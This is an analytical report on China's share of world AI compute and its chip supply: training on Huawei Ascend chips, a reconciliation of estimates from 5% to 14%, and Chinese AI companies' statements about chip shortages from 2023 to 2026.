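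China Telecom, a state-owned company, has the best-documented case. Its technical report *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes training a model with 29 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) entirely on Ascend chips, and pretraining one with 285 billion on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The 910C multiplies large blocks of numbers well but is weaker at other arithmetic and has limited memory bandwidth. The engineers therefore gave the larger model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. They gained another 16% by changing how they divided the work among the chips.

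This shows that engineers can pretrain a model at a useful scale on Ascend chips when they design the model around them. The cluster is still small. On paper, its 8,192 chips equal about 6,300 H100s, while the largest American clusters had hundreds of thousands of chips in 2025. China Telecom says it is also training a model with more than a trillion parameters.

The evidence that DeepSeek can train its models on Huawei's Ascend chips is weaker than headlines suggest. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to a Shenzhen government announcement reported in James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training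 is further training of a model that has already been built. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper on adapting DeepSeek's V4 models with Ascend chips, also concerns post-training. DeepSeek plans to pretrain its next model, V5, on the Ascend 950, according to a Russian report, *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). V5 would be its first major model pretrained on Huawei's chips.

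The claims about Z.ai and Meituan rest on press reports. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), an article on models trained on local chips, names Z.ai's GLM-Image and Meituan's LongCat-2.0-Preview. It also names DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which suggests that it counts post-training too. Shen says Chinese companies are experimenting with moving the earlier phases of training to domestic chips, which is a fair summary of the situation in mid-2026. GLM-Image generates pictures, so it is weak evidence of whether Z.ai could train its main language models on domestic chips.

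Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei have made less progress. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the JuZhou image model was trained on 224 Hygon chips after substantial software engineering with the supplier. Together, those chips have the rated 16-bit speed of about 44 H100s.

Alibaba may change this. In November 2026 it announced that it was training its next models on chips from its T-Head unit and expected most future models to depend entirely on Chinese chips, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. The Vietnamese site took the story from the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, and the claim about future models is only a forecast.

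### Large companies before small ones

The biggest known users of Chinese chips are Huawei, which uses its own at Horinger, and China Telecom. Alibaba also has its own chip designer. Smaller developers have to buy what is left, and Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu has admitted that demand in China exceeds what the company can supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. This is only indirect evidence that large companies get chips first, since Huawei may also favour some small customers whose models would help promote its chips.

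Smaller companies also have a harder time using the chips they do get. Rewriting software for an unfamiliar chip takes roughly the same work whether a company has a hundred or ten thousand, so a small buyer has to do much more work per chip. China Telecom could spread that work over 8,192 chips, while DeepSeek couldn't finish its training run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

Xu also claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. He gave no figures, but the claim is easy to believe because Nvidia's legal sales there were close to zero for more than a year.

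## China's measured share of world AI compute

At the end of 2025, China had roughly 6% to 14% of the world's AI compute, depending on which chips one counts. Chips that Chinese companies had bought legally from American firms or from Huawei made up about 6%. Counting every AI chip inside China, including smuggled ones, raises the share to about 10%, and adding chips that Chinese companies rented abroad raises it to about 14%. The share from legal purchases was down from about 10% two years earlier, while the share counting all chips inside China fell only slightly, if at all.

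### From 5% to 14%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest published estimate of Chinese companies' share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. The estimate counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought, but leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the products of Huawei's Chinese rivals. By the same method, Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, more than four times as much as all Chinese companies together.

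This figure is fairly reliable for what it covers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Chinese total relies mainly on Nvidia's reported revenue from the chips it made for China and on the assumption that Huawei sold all its Ascend chips in China. But the figure measures ownership, not use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page counts rented chips towards the cloud company that owns them.

A later estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips end up. It finds that the United States received 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Chips from before 2022 now add little to the total, so these figures are close to each country's share of all existing AI compute.

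ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e has the broadest scope, because it includes rented chips. ChinaTalk describes this as about an eighth of the world's compute, though 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh. Its separate counts for each source of chips show how the published estimates fit together:

| Chips counted | Added H100e | Running total | Share of 20 million | Published estimate closest in scope |
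|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal American chips | 463,000 | 0.46 million | 2.3% | |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 1.16 million | 5.8% | Epoch AI, by owner: just over 5% |
| Other Chinese-designed chips | 203,000 | 1.37 million | 6.8% | |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 9.1% | Epoch AI, from customs records: about 10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2.84 million | 14.2% | ChinaTalk: 2.8 million H100e |

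Part of the small difference from Epoch AI's 5% figure at the Huawei step comes from an error that Epoch AI corrected nine days after publishing that figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that its ownership data had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. Dividing 1.16 million by the uncorrected total of 21 million, instead of 20 million, gives a share of 5.5%.

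The customs-based 10% also appears to include smuggled chips, though this is less certain. Legal and Chinese-made chips alone come to 6.8%. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling gives 9.1%, and using Epoch AI's higher median of 660,000 H100e instead gives 10.1%. Smuggled servers can also show up in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Exporters' records alone would miss most of those servers.

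Epoch AI changed its ownership data in the same direction. On 30 April 2026, a little over three weeks after publishing the 5% figure, it added smuggled Nvidia chips to the Chinese total. With its median estimate of smuggling, China's share at the end of 2025 rises to about 9%. The increase comes entirely from the change in which chips Epoch counts.

Nvidia is still well ahead of Huawei as a source of AI compute in China if smuggled chips are counted. Legal sales come to about 700,000 H100e from Huawei and 440,000 from Nvidia, but smuggling adds 660,000 H100e, nearly all of it from Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's original announcement reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source, which is true only of legal sales.

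### How precise the total is

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for its total, or 9% to 24% of the world's compute. This range is probably too wide. The low ends of the estimates for legal, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips add up to almost exactly the bottom of the range, and the high ends add up to almost exactly the top. The true total would be that low or high only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction by about the maximum amount. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e, or 11% to 20%.

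The errors may not be independent, though. The estimates of smuggling and rental both include an allowance for undiscovered cases, and a researcher who is too cautious about one may be too cautious about the other. ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is right to within a factor of ten. Its demand-side estimate, also about 2.8 million, gives that total only weak support.

The world total of 20 million H100e is the better match for ChinaTalk's count because it runs to the end of 2025. When Epoch AI first released its sales data in January 2026, the total was just over 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Dividing ChinaTalk's 2.8 million by that older total would give China 19%.

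### The 15% figure from GPU clusters

The most familiar estimate of China's share is older and uses a different method. Pilz and colleagues searched for public information about individual clusters of AI chips and found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China about 15%. They counted a cluster only if it was at least 1% as powerful as the world's leading one when it opened. By March 2025 the threshold was about 2,000 H100e, so a Chinese company with a few hundred smuggled chips would not appear.

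Much of the gap between 15% and the other estimates comes from the unit of measurement. Pilz and colleagues calculated the shares from 16-bit operations. Chips calculate faster when each number takes up fewer bits of memory and is less precise, and an H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The paper also gives totals of 850,000 H100e for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. On those figures, China's share is at most 11%.

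This difference seems to come from how the paper converts older or poorly documented machines. If a cluster's chips don't support 8-bit arithmetic, the conversion divides their 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, which halves their count. Converting China's 16-bit total this way gives about 95,000 H100e, close to the paper's 110,000, so the paper probably converted most of the Chinese machines this way. Some of them may have chips that can do fast 8-bit arithmetic but were described only by their 16-bit speed. In that case, China's share was between 11% and 15%.

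A bigger problem is that the dataset seems to severely undercount China. It contains an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues found 43% of Meta's chips but only 3% of ByteDance's and none that they could identify as Tencent's. They found between 20% and 37% of all H100s and H200s, but only about 2% of the A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia made for China.

But the dataset also includes many Chinese clusters with a reported speed and no chip type. To check the Chinese total, Pilz and colleagues compared it with estimates from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. The totals are in EFLOPS, or billion billion operations per second, at 16-bit precision:

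| End of year | Chinese clusters in the dataset | IDC's total for China | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

By this test, the dataset covers China at least about as well as it covers the rest of the world, and its coverage of China doubled in 2024. The combined computing power of the Chinese clusters in the dataset grew 3.5-fold that year, while IDC's total grew 1.7-fold, so about half of the apparent growth came from finding more machines. If coverage of China had stayed at 10% and coverage elsewhere had been unchanged, China's share in March 2025 would have been about 8% instead of 15%.

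The Federal Reserve (2026) used later figures from Epoch AI and treated the Chinese ones as lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers have verified. This is reasonable for China's total but not for its percentage share, because the dataset also omits most American capacity.

Epoch AI has since retired the dataset, which still put China's share at 15% in its last update, in May 2025. Epoch AI now directs readers to a database that follows individual large data centres, partly through satellite images. It doesn't explain the change in detail, but public announcements had become a weak basis for comparing countries. China stopped submitting machines to the main international ranking of supercomputers in 2022, and American cloud companies have little reason to describe more than a few of their largest clusters. Outsiders also can't easily check the Chinese entries, because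 Epoch AI removed their names and rounded their values to one significant figure. It did so to protect its sources, since some Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports had been redacted or replaced with malware.

### The peak of 40% in 2022

The cluster dataset is the only one of these sources with shares from before the controls. It puts China's share at about 20% at the start of 2019, about 40% at the start of 2022 and 15% in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues aren't sure that the 40% figure is accurate, so the size of the fall since 2022 is uncertain.

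Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer from 2021, made up almost a third of China's measured AI compute at the end of that year. Its processors mainly do the work of ordinary computer processors, and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count them as AI chips. Without OceanLight, China's share of world AI compute at the start of 2022 would have been about 31%.

Frontier, a single American machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had almost as large an effect in the other direction. It was running by June 2022 and had three-quarters as much computing power as all the Chinese clusters in the dataset combined at the start of that year. If nothing else had opened then, Frontier would have lowered China's share from 40% to 31%, several months before the first controls. The dataset is good evidence that China's share was higher in early 2022 than in 2025, but poor evidence of how far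 it fell or when the fall began.

### China's official totals

Chinese officials put the country's total "intelligent computing power" at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. Neither figure can be converted into H100e without assuming a number format, which Chinese announcements often omit.

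| Official total | H100e if 16-bit | Share of world stock | H100e if 8-bit | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 788 EFLOPS, June 2025 | 0.8 million | 7% | 0.4 million | 3.5% |
| 1,590 EFLOPS, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 8% | 0.8 million | 4% |

The June shares are based on the assumption that the world's stock grew at a steady percentage rate in 2025, from about 6.7 million H100e to 20 million, which puts it at 11.5 million in the middle of the year.

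The totals are probably in 16-bit operations. IDC's total for the end of 2024 was 725 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, and 788 EFLOPS is a plausible increase six months later. If the totals were in 8-bit operations, China would also have had only 800,000 H100e at the end of 2025, well below the 1.16 million in legal American chips and Huawei chips alone.

The two official totals are hard to reconcile because they imply that China added about 810,000 H100e in the second half of 2025. Huawei sold chips equivalent to about 132,000 H100e in the last quarter, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, or about 264,000 over two such quarters. Even if every chip that Epoch AI thinks was smuggled in during 2025 had arrived in the second half, Huawei's sales and smuggled chips would total under 750,000. China's smaller chipmakers could have supplied the rest, but more likely the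 June figure was out of date or the two totals count different things. The increase over the whole of 2025, about 870,000 H100e, is much easier to believe.

IDC's figures for earlier years are more consistent with the chip counts. Its total for China rose by 159,000 H100e in 2023, and Chinese companies bought about 155,000 H100e of A800s and H800s in the year to October 2023. In 2024, IDC's total rose by 311,000 H100e, while legal purchases and Huawei's output came to about 315,000. These counts exclude smuggled chips but roughly match both increases, as we should expect if the owners of smuggled chips don't report them.

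IDC's total is higher than the chip counts mainly because it starts from a larger base. It was about 263,000 H100e at the end of 2022, but China had bought only about 63,000 H100e of recent American chips by October of that year. The other 200,000 or so must be mostly older, weaker or Chinese-made hardware. Adding 200,000 to the 1.37 million H100e of legal and Chinese-made chips at the end of 2025 gives 1.57 million, almost the same as the official 1.6 million. This agreement suggests that the official total is a fair count of the chips China acknowledges having, but it could be a coincidence, since it depends so much on the assumed number format.

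### Why 15%, 10% and 5% are not a trend

Three estimates of China's share of world AI compute are, in order of publication, 15%, 5% and 10%. They measure different things, so together they don't show whether the share has fallen. The 15% is for large clusters located in China in March 2025, measured in 16-bit operations. The 5% is for chips that Chinese companies had bought legally by the end of 2025, and the 10% is for chips that have ended up in China since 2022.

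The three estimates are much closer when put on the same basis. Measured in H100 equivalents, the cluster figure drops to 11% or less. The ownership figure rises to about 10% after adding smuggled chips and chips from Huawei's Chinese rivals. All three estimates therefore suggest that China has had around 10% of the world's AI compute within its borders.

China's share of Nvidia's revenue can't be compared with these figures either, because Chinese buyers paid far more per unit of rated speed. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data, an H20 cost about $12,000 in 2024, or about $80,000 per H100e, while buyers elsewhere paid about $28,000 for an H100.

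### What has fallen since 2022

Epoch AI reports that China's share in its ownership data has decreased over time. The size of the decrease depends on the starting year, because Epoch's sales estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. A share for 2022 therefore counts only Nvidia's chips. Adding the other designers can lower a country's share even if it has lost no chips. Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025, so a country with 19% of Nvidia's chips and no others would have had about 12% of that total.

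The chip counts give a rough estimate of China's share from the end of 2023 onward. If the world's stock tripled in 2025, it was about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If other designers' shipments grew at the same rate, the world's stock was about 2.2 million H100e at the end of 2023. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024. Subtracting Huawei's estimated 2025 output from ChinaTalk's total gives about 450,000 Ascend chips made in 2024. The numbers for smuggled chips are Epoch AI's median estimates.

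| End of year | World stock | Legal American and Huawei chips | Share | With smuggled chips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.2 million | 0.22 million | 10% | 0.24 million | 11% |
| 2024 | 6.7 million | 0.53 million | 8% | 0.71 million | 11% |
| 2025 | 20 million | 1.16 million | 6% | 1.82 million | 9% |

China's share of world AI compute, counting only legal American chips and Huawei chips, fell by about two-fifths in two years. Some of that fall reflects a shift towards the largest American companies, which also reduced other owners' shares. The five biggest, including Google and Microsoft, owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else's combined share fell from 37% to 29%, or by about a fifth, while Chinese companies' share fell about twice as fast.

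Adding smuggled chips nearly eliminates the fall, with the share going from 11% to 9%. That change is far too small to measure with these estimates, since Epoch AI's range for smuggling alone would put the 2025 share anywhere between 7% and 14%. The table also leaves out Huawei's Chinese rivals, because ChinaTalk gives only totals for them, not yearly figures. They would add a percentage point in 2025 and probably less in 2023, so the real fall may have been even smaller.

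There is no comparable series for the share of the world's AI compute that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. That share was about 14% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies started renting much more compute abroad after the October 2023 rules. If they rented little before then, the share rose between 2023 and 2025.

China's share before the end of 2023 is harder to reconstruct. From the end of 2022 to the end of 2024, IDC's total for China grew 2.8-fold, while the world's stock grew 5-fold to 11-fold, based on published growth rates of 2.3-fold to 3.3-fold a year. On IDC's measure, China's share therefore fell by about 45% to 75%. This comparison exaggerates the fall because IDC seems to miss most smuggled chips and its total includes older hardware that the world counts leave out. China's growth had also slowed before the controls could have had much effect. IDC's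 total grew 2.1-fold in 2021 and 1.7-fold in 2022, and the first controls were in force for less than three months of 2022.

At the end of 2025, China's share of world AI compute was still set to fall. Huawei sold 132,000 H100e in the last quarter, about 2.9% of the 4.5 million sold worldwide, and legal American sales to China were close to zero. Chinese companies were therefore getting new chips legally at only about half the rate they needed to keep a 6% share. Smuggled chips made up another 3.6% of new compute in 2025, and China's smaller chipmakers supplied perhaps 1%. Together, these sources bring China's share of new compute to between 7% and 8%, below its 9% or 10% share of existing compute.

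Estimates from 2026 are consistent with such a fall. Figures from the Institute for Progress in October implied that Chinese companies had access to a little over 4 million H100e, including about 1 million they rented. The world's stock was probably about 42 million H100e by the end of September, if sales had kept doubling every nine months. China's accessible share would then be about 10%, compared with 14% at the end of 2025, or just under 8% excluding rented chips. This comparison combines two studies with different methods, so some of the drop may not be real. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of about 10% for chips inside China, published the same month, suggests a smaller fall or none.

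## What Chinese AI companies say about shortage

Chinese AI companies have complained of chip shortages since 2023. Tencent, one of the country's largest internet companies, ran short of chips for its cloud customers first, and didn't expect a shortage to slow its own model training until November 2026. A count of the country's chips doesn't show what its companies gave up first because they had too few.

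Most of these statements come from earnings calls, fundraising meetings and conferences, where speakers had reasons to sound calmer or more worried than they were. Demand for AI computing also rose everywhere, so Chinese companies could run short even if China's share of the world's compute stayed the same.

### Living off stockpiles, 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, a month after Washington barred the A800 and H800, Tencent's president Martin Lau said the company had "enough chips" to develop its AI model, Hunyuan. Tencent had been the first company to order H800s, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*. Lau expected the new rules to make it harder for cloud customers to rent AI chips from Tencent. He planned to run finished models on weaker chips where possible, keep most of the best chips for training, and look for Chinese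 training chips.

Alibaba sounded more worried that month. It cancelled a plan to spin off its cloud business and blamed the controls, which it said might "materially and adversely affect" its ability to serve customers. Alibaba had to explain the cancellation, but it was worried about the same customers as Tencent.

By June 2024, several companies were reportedly rationing their services. *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) relays a report by The Information that the video platform Kuaishou had limited access to a test version of its video generator. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were telling corporate customers with heavy needs to wait. The start-up Moonshot AI was warning users of its chatbot that computing power might run out at peak hours.

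Lim says Chinese companies were running down their stockpiles and had little interest in the weaker chips Nvidia made for China. Sales figures don't support the claim of little interest, since Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024. Companies were therefore rationing while buying large numbers of chips well suited to running models. China's share of world AI compute stayed at about 11% that year, including smuggled chips. Demand most likely grew even faster than supply, so the rationing is poor evidence of a falling share.

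In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips". His claim is somewhat more credible because a hedge fund he had founded was paying for DeepSeek and he had no plans to raise money, so he had no investors to impress. But he also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of that disadvantage to less efficient model designs and training, and half to less efficient use of data. Better engineering could therefore relieve part of the shortage without more chips.

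Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, said in a speech the same month that China had to develop AI on the assumption that its computing power was limited (Sun, 2024, *The Development of AI Chips Should Not Rely Solely on Advanced Processes*). Zhang was not neutral, since Huawei sells the main alternative to Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model shows how much a company could do with stockpiled chips. DeepSeek trained V3 for about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, a total of almost 2.8 million chip-hours, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. It released the model more than a year after Washington banned H800 exports to China, and the training used under 2% of the H800s that China had bought.

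DeepSeek could have been short of chips even though it reported using few to train V3. Its figures cover only the final training run and exclude earlier research and experiments. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a final run may take a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model. If so, V3 needed at least 14 million chip-hours in total.

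### After the H20 ban, 2025

Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. A month later, when an analyst asked how US trade policy was affecting Tencent, Lau said the company had "a pretty strong stockpile", enough to train models for "a few more generations". *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) adds that Tencent was getting good results from smaller training clusters. Lau also argued that running models twice as efficiently would be like having twice as many chips. So his forecast depended on efficiency gains as well as the stockpile.

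In August Lau repeated that Tencent had enough chips for training and several ways to run its models, according to CNA's *Tencent says US AI chip import situation unclear as governments negotiate*. Tencent also said in 2025 that a chip shortage was limiting the growth of its cloud business because it was using chips itself before renting them to others, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. The two claims are compatible, since Lau had planned in 2023 to keep the best chips for training and let cloud customers go short.

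Tencent's capital spending is harder to dress up than its forecasts. CNA gives the figures up to mid-2025, and the later ones come from The Straits Times:

| Period | Spending per quarter, billion yuan | Supply of Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 36.6 | H20 on sale |
| January to March 2025 | 27.5 | H20 on sale |
| April to June 2025 | 19.1 | Washington restricts the H20 |
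| July to December 2025 | about 16 | Almost no legal sales |
| January to March 2026 | 31.9 | Washington allows the H200, but none arrive |
| April to June 2026 | 52.8 | Still no H200s |
| July to September 2026 | 81.4 | Tencent receives its first H200s |

Tencent's capital spending fell by more than half between late 2024 and late 2025, as it would if the company couldn't buy the chips it wanted. But the fall began while the H20 was still on sale, and Lau said in August 2025 that Tencent wanted to "spend smartly", so some of it was probably by choice. Spending then rose fivefold by the third quarter of 2026. Several large internet companies reportedly obtained about 10,000 H200s each, too few to account for much of that rise, so Tencent was probably buying many Chinese chips. The rise overstates how much computing power Tencent gained, because chip prices were rising and capital spending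 also pays for buildings and other equipment.

In December 2025, seven months after Lau predicted that Tencent's chip stockpile would last for generations of models, Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s through a Japanese company. It may still have had plenty of H800s by then, but they were at least two years old and apparently no longer enough for the models it wanted to build.

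Start-ups had less to fall back on. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, which topped the rankings for openly available models, and within days the company apologised for how slowly it ran. An article in Mint that month blamed the loss of the H20, until then the preferred chip in China for running models, though it found that the best-funded Chinese developers were still starting training runs comparable in size to Western ones. However, Moonshot had warned of shortages at peak hours a year earlier, when it could still buy H20s. The ban probably worsened an existing shortage, just as a successful launch was bringing in new users.

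DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model that summer because it feared similar slowdowns. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint in January 2026, attributes DeepSeek's difficulties in 2025 to its failed attempt to train its next flagship model on Chinese chips. If both reports are about the same model, DeepSeek was short of chips for training as well as for serving users.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also had a way around the shortage because they publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. American hosting companies could serve Moonshot's Kimi K2 on Nvidia chips that Moonshot couldn't buy. Chip counts don't reflect this outside hosting, which helped the models find users but didn't improve Moonshot's own service.

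Alibaba was less exposed because it had a large cloud business, and its best model that July was only about a quarter of the size of Kimi K2. But by November 2025 it was rationing too. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said Alibaba couldn't install servers fast enough to keep up with demand. Alibaba gave priority to customers who used the full range of its cloud services and put those who only rented chips for simple inference last, according to ServerNews.

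Wu also said that Alibaba was running even its three- to five-year-old chips at full capacity. He was arguing that AI was not a bubble, so he had a reason to stress high demand. Still, his remark supports the expectation that Chinese companies would keep old chips in use when they couldn't buy new ones. The shortage was limiting the growth of Alibaba's cloud business, but its revenue had grown by 34% over the year.

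### What researchers said in January 2026

Some of the bluntest public statements came from researchers at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Legal imports of AI chips had been close to zero for nine months, and companies were waiting for the Chinese government to let them buy H200s. Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies put huge amounts of computing into research on their next models, while his team was "stretched thin" and used most of its resources to meet customer demand.

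AI companies normally use most of their compute to serve customers. Heim and Huang put the usual share at 60 to 80%. But Chinese companies have less left for research. The investment bank UBS estimated that capital spending by China's leading internet companies in 2025 was about a tenth of that by their American peers. If both groups had spent the same share of it on chips, paid the same prices and used 70% of the chips to serve customers, the Chinese companies would have added about a tenth as much compute for research. They probably added less, because Chinese buyers had been paying much more for each unit of rated speed.

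Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), told the conference that the gap with the United States might be widening. His company had raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange that same month and had little to gain from pessimism. But his remark, as quoted, is about AI in general and doesn't mention chips. Yao Shunyu, who had recently left OpenAI to lead Tencent's AI work, called chip-manufacturing capacity "the primary bottleneck". Lau had been much more reassuring five months earlier, perhaps largely because he was speaking to investors rather than at a conference.

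Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* drew a similar conclusion in May 2026, after a tour of several prominent Chinese AI companies. It cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

### The transcript attributed to Liang

In July 2026 a purported transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors in May spread online. Bloomberg had not verified it (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). A few days later DeepSeek suspended its next round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports about his comments, according to people familiar with the matter. His reaction suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine, but it doesn't confirm any particular number. News accounts also differ on how far Liang said China lags behind US AI. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng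 says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports 6 to 18 months, while Swissinfo's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* reports 12 to 18.

In the transcript, Liang calls computing resources the biggest gap with the United States and says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If he was counting in H100s, that is about 0.7% of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. His figure looks much lower than the 50,000 chips outsiders had credited DeepSeek with by early 2025, but both could be right if the 50,000 included many of the weaker H20s. For example, 15,000 full-strength chips and 35,000 H20s would come to about 20,000 H100 equivalents.

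Liang apparently added that DeepSeek was buying every chip it could find at a reasonable price. In 2024 he had said that money was not the problem, but his new remark seems to imply that some chips were available at prices he was unwilling or unable to pay. DeepSeek had just raised about $7 billion in its first funding round open to outside investors.

The most detailed claim in the transcript is that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models but not for training, where he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips. He concludes that the allocation could plausibly meet DeepSeek's current demand from users and do much of its post-training. If so, DeepSeek was mainly short of chips for pretraining new models. Consistent with this,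 The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported in September that Liang had told investors he expected Huawei to deliver training chips as early as the fourth quarter.

Liang said that DeepSeek lacked high-quality labelled data as well as chips, according to the excerpts translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He attributed the data shortage to time, because American companies had started earlier, and expected Chinese developers to largely solve it within a year.

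### Moonshot runs short again, July 2026

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July 2026, two days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model. The company said demand was nearing the limits of its capacity and that it would reserve its computing power for existing subscribers. Users had already noticed that K3 was slower than the best American models, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026).

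Moonshot was trying to raise up to $2 billion at the time and preparing for a possible stock market listing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push*. Announcing that it had too many customers was therefore good publicity, but turning away paying customers meant losing revenue, so the shortage was probably real.

This was the third summer in a row that Moonshot had run short of capacity. In 2024 Chinese companies could buy H20s freely, in 2025 they had just lost access to them, and in 2026 they were receiving very few of the H200s that Washington had approved. A fast-growing start-up can run short under any of these conditions, so Moonshot's shortages are weak evidence about China's total supply. Publishing K3's weights would probably also help less than publishing K2's had, because analysts expected few users to pay for the hardware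 to run such a large model themselves.

### From serving customers to training, November 2026

The US government announced its rule against large-scale rental abroad on 16 November 2026. Two days later, Lau told investors that the rule would probably slow the development of Tencent's next model. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that cloud revenue would not suffer much, because the cloud business mainly runs finished models and could run them on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

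Tencent's expectations had reversed since 2023, when it expected to have enough chips for training but too few for cloud customers. Chinese chips had become good enough to run its models, but its training now depended on newer Nvidia chips abroad. ServerNews' *Tencent* mentions reports that Tencent had rented 100,000 chips from the American cloud company Oracle to speed up its AI development, and that Oracle withdrew from the deal in November. Tencent would hardly have needed so many if it still had enough high-end chips at home.

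Mitchell had a reason to reassure investors, since shares in Chinese cloud companies had fallen the day before. Lau was less confident about chip rental, which he said the restrictions might affect. His warning about the next model is more believable than Tencent's earlier reassurances, because investors don't like to hear that a product will be late. But it also gives Tencent an excuse if the model disappoints.

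On 19 November Wu said that 2027 and 2028 could be the two tightest years for computing power in China. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reported that Alibaba might lower its long-term target for computing capacity, and that the new rule would hold its cloud revenue growth to between 30% and 45% in the next financial year. Wu expected growth to recover to over 50% in 2028 and Chinese chip production to expand after that.

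His forecast serves the interests of Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, which had confidentially applied for a stock market listing earlier that month. Even so, it shows a severe shortage can coincide with rapid growth. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services had just risen 53% and its capital spending 60%.

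### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The clearest reports of delayed models concern two start-ups and appear in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which cites unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but had not done so by late that month. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so its next, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027.

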